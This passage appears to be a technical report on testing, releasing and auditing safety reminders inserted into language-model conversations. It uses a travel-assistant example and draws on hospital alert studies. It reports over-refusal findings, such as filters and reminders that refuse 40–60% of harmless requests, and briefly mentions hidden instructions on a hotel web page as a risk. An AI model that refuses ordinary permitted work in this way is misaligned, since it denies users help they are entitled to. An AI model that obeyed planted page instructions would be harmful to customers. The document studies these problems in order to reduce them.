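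Ordinary questions can be a harder test than look-alikes. Another defence, a filter that rejects text with unusual wording, refused 43–45% of the ordinary questions but only 12–20% of the look-alikes, depending on the model. This may be because real users' messages are messier than benchmark sentences. Zhang and colleagues recommend this kind of filter for general-purpose assistants because it barely lowered scores on maths and knowledge tests. But it seems a poor choice for an assistant if it would refuse more than four in ten of its users' ordinary questions.

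For a gated reminder, the most useful cases are real harmless conversations that set off the trigger. The developer can collect them by running the trigger in record-only mode and having people check which flags were false. These conversations show the reminder's effect in the contexts where it will appear, including late in a long session.

### How many tasks a test needs

Suppose the travel assistant completes 70% of harmless tasks, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 67% at the usual 5% significance level. If it tests the versions with and without the reminder on different tasks, each version needs

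$$\frac{7.85 \times (0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.67 \times 0.33)}{0.03^2} \approx 3{,}760$$

tasks. Running both versions on the same tasks is much cheaper, because the test then depends only on tasks where one version succeeds and the other fails. If a share $d$ of tasks change outcome in this way, the company needs about

$$\frac{7.85 \times d}{0.03^2}$$

tasks. For example, 5.5% might fail only with the reminder and 2.5% only without it, which gives the 3-point fall and $d = 8\%$. The company then needs about 700 tasks, or 1,400 runs in total instead of 7,520.

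The saving from pairing depends on how often outcomes change. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), adding evidence to questions about videos changed 2.5% to 7.5% of outcomes, so 8% is realistic for some single-answer tests. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that pairing reduced the number of tasks needed on public leaderboards by a median factor of 2.15. Kotawala also warns about a common shortcut, multiplying the result of a calculator for separate groups by one minus the correlation between the paired results. With three of five common formulas and tools, this gives about half the number of tasks needed.

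Agents need larger tests because their results vary more. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran programming agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks, changing nothing between runs. Each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a 3-point drop in a single run could easily be noise.

Their results also show how large $d$ can be without any reminder. In one set-up, the Devstral-2 model solved 76.2% of tasks at least once in five attempts but 49.1% on all five, leaving 27.1% with mixed results. Two attempts at a task with mixed results differ 40% or 60% of the time, depending on how the five split, so 11% to 16% of outcomes would change between two runs of the same set-up. At those rates, detecting a 3-point fall takes about 950 to 1,400 paired tasks. Running each task several times reduces this noise but does not replace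 a varied set of tasks.

The formula also shows what a small test can miss. With $n$ paired tasks, the smallest loss that a test has an 80% chance of detecting is

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

With the 56 tasks in LPS-Bench, the smallest loss the test could reliably detect is about 11 percentage points, even if only 8% of outcomes change. The test could therefore have missed a serious loss, and the 8.9-point fall for Llama-3.1-8B, a net difference of five tasks, could be chance. A sample chosen to measure safety may also be too small to measure capability loss. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) planned for at least 197 risky conversations per model, enough to detect a change about as large as a fall from 70% to 60%. With 197 harmless tasks and 8% of outcomes changing, a developer would miss a 4-point loss about half the time.

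Measuring the effect of a gated reminder across all traffic wastes most of the sample. If the reminder appears in 1% of harmless conversations and lowers the success rate in those by 3 percentage points, the overall rate falls by only 0.03 points. Detecting that would take about 37 million conversations in each group. The company should run the trigger in both groups, withhold the reminder in one, and compare only the harmless conversations where the trigger fired. It would need 3,760 of those per group, or 7,520 in all, which it could collect from about 752,000 harmless conversations.

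### OpenAI's comparison of ordinary chats

When OpenAI introduced its safety summaries in May 2026, it compared responses to everyday chats with and without the summaries. It found the responses broadly comparable, with no meaningful user preference for either version. This evidence is useful because it covers ordinary use and people's reactions to whole replies. But OpenAI doesn't report how many comparisons it made or how large a preference it would have considered meaningful.

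A preference test can easily miss rare damage. Suppose the summary makes 2% of replies clearly worse and has no effect on the rest. If users always prefer the better reply in those cases and choose at random otherwise, they will prefer the version without the summary $0.98 \times 50\% + 2\% = 51\%$ of the time. Detecting that 1-point difference from an even split takes almost 20,000 comparisons. With 400, the margin of error is about 5 points either way.

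Users may also fail to notice a mistake in a fluent answer, or prefer a friendly reply to a more accurate one. Comparing individual replies would not show whether people stop confiding in ChatGPT after several guarded answers.

A summary about self-harm should make no difference to a request for a pasta recipe, so a test made up mostly of such chats is a poor measure of harder cases. Summaries are more likely to worsen answers to harmless questions that resemble the earlier danger, such as a nursing student's question about overdoses. A better test would add both accurate and inaccurate summaries to chats like this, then check whether the answers were still correct and complete.

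## Setting, releasing and auditing a reminder policy

A developer should send a reminder when it is likely to prevent more harm than it causes by spoiling harmless replies. With plausible figures, a reminder sent only in flagged conversations passes this test easily. The same reminder sent in every conversation passes only if a harmful reply is about 200 times as bad as a spoiled harmless one. These figures go out of date, and hospital alerts have often broken without anyone noticing, so developers should also check a reminder regularly after releasing it.

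### From a list of risks to one reminder

The travel company begins by listing what could go wrong and choosing the simplest effective response to each risk.

| Risk | Response |
|---|---|
| A customer asks about a booking that someone else made | The database withholds the booking |
| A traveller on a group booking asks for another traveller's room number | The software sends a reminder when a monitor flags the question |
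| The assistant cancels the wrong non-refundable flight | The customer confirms the flight and the amount they would lose |
| A hotel's web page contains hidden instructions | The software checks each action before it runs |
| The assistant flatters customers in long chats | The opening system prompt contains a rule against flattery |

Only the second risk calls for a reminder. The software has to load the whole group booking to help one traveller, so the model's input includes everyone's room numbers and the model has to determine which ones it may share. Only the organiser, who made the booking, may be given the other travellers' details.

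Designers can easily skip this step and add a warning for everything. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 clinicians and staff at Brigham and Women's Hospital. A doctor who helps design the hospital's alerts said that people always choose a software fix over changing how they work, because changing a process is hard.

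### The decision rule

This rule refines the earlier test for choosing a response. As before, $p$ is the chance that a flagged conversation is risky. Let $b$ be the fall in the share of harmful replies that the reminder causes in risky conversations, and $H$ the harm of one such reply. Let $c$ be the added chance that the reminder spoils a harmless reply, and $C$ the cost of one spoiled reply. The reminder is worth sending when

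$$p\,b\,H > (1-p)\,c\,C, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{H}{C} > \frac{(1-p)\,c}{p\,b}.$$

The company can measure $p$, $b$ and $c$, but $H$ and $C$ are judgements. It takes $p = 8.3\%$ from the earlier monitor example and $b = 40$ points from the replay example, and assumes that $c = 8$ points. The break-even ratio is then

$$\frac{0.917 \times 0.08}{0.083 \times 0.40} \approx 2.2,$$

so a harmful reply must be at least 2.2 times as costly as a spoiled one. If the company sent the same text in every conversation, $p$ would be the share of all conversations that are risky, 0.1%, and the ratio would rise to about 200.

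The company can estimate $H/C$ by asking its staff how many customer questions they would let the assistant answer badly to keep one room number private. Suppose the answers range from 20 to 100, and the company settles on 50. The gated reminder passes and the always-on version fails across that whole range, so the staff don't need to agree on a number.

All of these inputs are illustrative. The table changes one at a time and leaves the others as they were.

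| Change | Harmful reply must be at least this many times as costly |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2 |
| The monitor's false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.1% ($p = 47\%$) | 0.2 |
| The false-alarm rate rises to 10% ($p = 0.9\%$) | 22 |
| The reminder prevents less harm ($b = 10$ points) | 8.9 |
| The reminder spoils more replies ($c = 67$ points) | 18.5 |
| The reminder spoils fewer replies ($c = 1$ point) | 0.3 |

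The 67-point case matches DART's reminder, which orders a refusal, so the assumed 8 points suits only a milder text.

The break-even ratio depends heavily on which harmless cases the developer tests. SafeRemind raised refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous by 14.8 points, but Kim and colleagues found that it lowered the score on GPQA's science questions by only 2.5 points. It also increased safe answers by 37 points. If one request in a thousand were harmful, the break-even ratio would be about 400 using the refusals and about 70 using the science score.

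The rule checks only whether a reminder is better than none, so a bad reminder can pass. At a ratio of 50, the company's reminder would pass even if it spoiled every harmless reply it reached, because the break-even ratio would be only 28. The company should therefore also compare possible reminders by net benefit, $pbH - (1-p)cC$.

### When a cheaper wording can be always on

Suppose the company finds a gentler text that prevents as much harm but spoils only one harmless reply in a thousand, so $c = 0.1$ points. Sending it in every conversation has a break-even ratio of about 2.5, almost as low as the original gated reminder's.

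But the company could also send the gentler text only to flagged conversations, so it should look at what the extra reminders add. The monitor leaves 989,110 of the million conversations unflagged, and 100 of those are risky. For them the break-even ratio is

$$\frac{989{,}010 \times 0.001}{100 \times 0.40} \approx 25.$$

At a ratio of 50, reminding everyone is worthwhile with the gentler text but not with the original, because the same calculation for the original gives about 2,000.

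At the company's ratio of 50, an always-on reminder is better than a gated one if $c$ is below about 0.2 percentage points, or one spoiled reply in 500. If the gentler text prevented only half as much harm, the limit would be 0.1 points. Showing that $c$ is below 0.2 points would take about 1,500 varied harmless conversations with no spoiled replies. The company hasn't run that test, so it starts with a gated reminder.

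### The company's first policy

| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A monitor flags a question about another traveller, and the customer did not organise the trip |
| Text | "Someone else made this group booking. Share only this customer's own details. You can offer to pass on a message. If a request doesn't need another traveller's details, carry on as normal." |
| Position | A separate system message after the question, before the software loads the booking |
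| Repetition | Once, then again if a summary removes it or the risk changes |
| Backup | The software blocks any reply that contains another traveller's room number |
| Owner | A named product manager, who must approve every change |
| Tested on | The main model and the fallback model, each by version |
| Review | Every three months, and before any change of model |

The backup can detect a room number but not a hint such as "two doors down from yours", so the reminder is still needed.

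The text is fixed, which makes it easier to test and audit than text a model writes each time, and it may also work better. In a comparison by Kim and colleagues, a fixed safety question produced safe answers to 90% of harmful requests, compared with 68% for wording adapted to each request. But naming the specific fault worked well in the persona study, so the company should test both kinds.

### Testing and releasing the reminder

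The first step is to test the reminder on every model that will receive it, because Zhang and colleagues found that a reminder's side effects can differ greatly between models. Anthropic now writes a different Claude Code system prompt for each model. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, reports that the newest models' prompt is 80% shorter, while older models keep the full version. The team found that long lists of prohibitions could confuse the newer models, especially when the prohibitions conflicted with a user's later instructions.

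If the company rewrites the reminder after a failed test, it needs to test the new version on new cases, because the rewrite may fix only the failures already found. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes safety software for language models. Its researchers used failures from the first round of testing to improve the software, then tested the new version on new items. Retesting also showed that models refused 61.5% of harmless agent tasks with a later version, compared with 42.3% without the software.

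In the same work, an automatic refusal detector agreed with a model judge on 52.2% of 410 replies in the first round and on 30.6% of replies in the second, so a simple count of refusals is not enough. The company should have people read a sample of replies, whichever automatic measure it uses.

Next, the company runs the trigger without sending the reminder. Brigham and Women's Hospital does this for up to a month before launching an alert, according to Khan and Schnipper. *Design and implementation of a clinical decision support tool* describes three palliative care alerts that ran silently in emergency departments for four weeks and fired 844 times in about 9,000 visits.

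With 100,000 conversations a week, the travel company's monitor should flag about 4,400 in four weeks. If staff read 400 of these and find 33 risky, $p$ is 8.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5.5% to 11%. This puts the break-even ratio between about 1.6 and 3.4, which is precise enough for this decision.

The company can then release the reminder to its own staff, to 1% of customers, to 10%, and finally to everyone. After its brevity instruction lowered Claude Code's performance in April 2026, Anthropic promised to gradually release any change that could make the model less capable, with "soak periods" to watch the change before extending it. It also wants more employees to use exactly the version that customers get. A bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning had passed code reviews, automated tests and staff use, partly because an internal experiment and a display change hid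 it.

A 1% release is useful mainly for finding technical faults. The monitor would flag about 11 of the 1,000 conversations it covers each week, and only about one of those 11 would be risky. The company can't learn from so few cases whether the reminder prevents harm, so a first week without incidents is not evidence of a safety benefit.

### Withholding the reminder at random

Random withholding gives the clearest evidence of a reminder's effect on real customers, but it may harm some of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in task success from 70% to 62%, the company would need about 550 harmless flagged conversations in each group. To get that many without the reminder, it would have to withhold the reminder from about 600 flagged conversations, because about 50 of them would be risky. With $b = 40$ points, about 20 more of those risky conversations would end in a harmful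 reply than if the reminder had been used.

Twenty disclosed room numbers seem like too much harm to accept when the company can replay saved conversations instead. It could also generate a second reply without the reminder and keep it hidden, although this measures only the next reply, and the hidden reply must not trigger any real actions.

Withholding a reminder in an experiment is easier to defend when the possible harm is small and reversible, another safeguard remains in place, and nobody yet knows whether the reminder helps. The kidney-injury trial is a useful precedent because its alert seemed obviously helpful but wasn't. The company should also decide in advance how many harmful replies would end the experiment, and have someone outside the product team track them.

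A gentler alternative is to give everyone a reminder and randomise the wording. This can show which version is better, but not whether either is better than no reminder. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* reports a trial that compared two versions of an alert recommending a beta-blocker, a heart drug. Clinicians engaged with 66 of 106 alerts from the researchers' carefully designed version and 17 of 59 from the commercial one. The first led to 15 prescriptions and the second to none. In *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, every clinician in the trial received alerts about doses of blood thinners, but only half could refer the case to a pharmacist. Only one clinician asked to be left out.

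### Alerts that broke unnoticed

An alert can stop firing without an error message. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital. One alert, which reminded doctors to check thyroid function in patients taking the heart drug amiodarone, stopped working after another system changed the drug's internal code. An alert about lead testing for children stopped after someone accidentally edited its rule. The other two failures made alerts fire wrongly, including one alert that recommended drugs such as aspirin to patients already taking such a drug.

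The researchers also surveyed 29 senior hospital informatics officers, 27 of whom had seen malfunctions at their own organisations. According to Healthcare IT News' *Clinical decision support malfunctions are widespread and persistent, AMIA says*, 62% named software upgrades as a cause, 62% named changes to codes or data fields, and 41% named accidentally switching a rule on or off. The survey is small, but Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar patterns across organisations and record systems.

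Sometimes an alert's surroundings change while the alert itself does not. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examines a Mayo Clinic alert about patients whose isolation precautions did not match their infection. Overrides of the alert rose sharply in April 2023, but technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. The clinic had ended universal masking for COVID-19 around that time.

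The trigger's accuracy can also drift. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* tracked models that predict kidney injury, delirium and sepsis. At one hospital, false alarms rose over the years even though the usual accuracy score and the frequency of the conditions stayed about the same. This was probably because patients' records had grown to include more observations. At a second hospital, the alert rate remained stable.

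Software for language models has similar faults. Claude Code lets developers write hooks, scripts that run at set moments and can add text to the model's context. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) records a fault, fixed on 15 April, that dropped text added by a hook before a tool call if the call then failed. A safety reminder sent this way would have been missing when the model decided what to try next. In August, Anthropic fixed another fault that sometimes sent the model the same reminder about tools twice.

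The travel company could easily have the same problem as in the amiodarone case. If its database team renamed the field that identifies a trip's organiser, the reminder's trigger might never match again. The company should therefore send artificial conversations through the live system every day, some that should trigger the reminder and some that should not. It should check that the reminder's text reaches the model exactly once in each conversation of the first kind and never in the second.

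### What to watch after release

The firing rate is the quickest measure to check. At 100,000 conversations a week, the company expects about 1,100 flags, and it should investigate any sudden rise or fall. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* (Douthit, Musser and colleagues, 2020) describes an alert whose weekly firings rose from 12,872 to 42,527 after a redesign. Software can help find such changes. In *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records*, all six statistical methods tested found known alert malfunctions. The company should also count flags by model, language and app version, because a trigger that fails only in the mobile app may barely change the total.

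Staff then read a sample of flagged conversations and use written criteria to decide whether the reminder applied. With the assumed figures, 400 reviews would give results like these.

| | Model withheld details or gave a worse answer | Model carried on as normal |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder applied | 26 | 7 |
| Reminder did not apply | 29 | 338 |

The model overrode the reminder in 345 of 400 cases (86%), but 98% of those overrides were appropriate. The seven inappropriate overrides and the 29 spoiled replies deserve most of the attention. The company should rerun those 29 cases without the reminder, since some of the replies might have been poor anyway.

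Harm that the trigger missed is harder to find because only about one in 10,000 unflagged conversations is risky, so reading 1,000 at random would probably turn up nothing. Searching the unflagged conversations with a second, more sensitive monitor and reading what it finds is better, as is tracing every report of a disclosed room number back to its conversation.

Complaints can reveal problems that tests have missed. In *Regression*, a developer reported that a malware reminder was stopping agents, a problem that had appeared once before. The company should turn each confirmed complaint into a permanent test case, so that an old fault can't return unnoticed. The Claude Code team similarly ranks users' complaints and builds tests for the most important ones. If there are too many comments to read, a language model can summarise them, as *Why do users override alerts?* proposes for clinicians'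 comments on alerts.

### Inventories and review committees

A developer with many reminders needs a list of them, because most of the trouble may come from a few. In an analysis that excluded drug interaction and allergy alerts, Al Wahsh and colleagues found that 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic produced nearly half of all overrides. They showed the worst ones to a panel of more than 30 clinicians, managers and technical staff, who could often explain the problem quickly. For example, an alert about suicidal thoughts fired because of an old diagnosis such as depression, even if the patient was in hospital for something else.

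Vanderbilt University Medical Center ranked its alerts before reviewing them. In *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, McCoy, Russo and colleagues gave each group of alerts a burden score: its total firings plus ten times the number of interruptive alerts that clinicians overrode. After volunteers reviewed 84 of the hospital's 419 alerts, weekly firings fell by 15.43%, or more than 70,000. The programme did not measure patient outcomes. A similar score for reminders should give the extra weight to replies that a reminder made worse, because a model can correctly ignore a reminder with almost no effort.

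Review is easy to neglect without a named owner. At NYU Langone Health, according to *Giving Your Electronic Health Record a Checkup After COVID-19*, software tells each alert's owner how often the alert fires and asks them to record a review, and a committee tracks the answers. At Brigham and Women's, a member of the information systems team told Khan and Schnipper that staff had neglected reviews after launch. The same person counted an alert as working well if it fired as designed, and considered a 20% acceptance rate very good. Clinicians cared more about whether an alert was relevant to the patient.

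The travel company needs only a small committee, with the reminder's owner, a privacy specialist, an engineer and someone from customer service. The owner should not be the only judge of whether the reminder works. The customer service member matters because an organiser who can't get their own group's room numbers will probably call the help desk.

### Rewriting or retiring a reminder

The decision rule also determines when to retire the reminder. With $H/C$ at 50 and the other inputs unchanged, the reminder stops being worthwhile if $p$ falls below about 0.4% or $b$ falls below about 1.8 points.

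| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| The trigger often flags organisers | Correct the trigger |
| The model ignores the reminder when it applies | Rewrite the text or rely on blocking |
| The reminder spoils many harmless replies | Try a gentler text and compare the two |
| $p$ or $b$ is below its limit | Retire the reminder |
| The software can now hide other travellers' rooms | Retire the reminder and test the new safeguard |
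| Harmful replies rise after a release | Return to the previous version while investigating |

Switching to a new model can suddenly change $b$ and $c$. If the new model discloses a room number in only 1% of risky conversations without a reminder, even a perfect reminder could prevent at most 1 point of harm, which is below the limit. About 170 varied replays without a disclosure would be reasonable evidence that the reminder is no longer worth sending. But the new model may need the reminder more, or refuse more harmless requests because of it, so the company should test the model with and without the reminder before switching. It would also have to refit a trigger like DART.

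When the company retires the reminder, it should change nothing else and keep the old version ready to restore. It should also leave the trigger running in record-only mode for a few months and have staff read the replies it flags. If disclosures reappear, the company can restore the reminder the same day.
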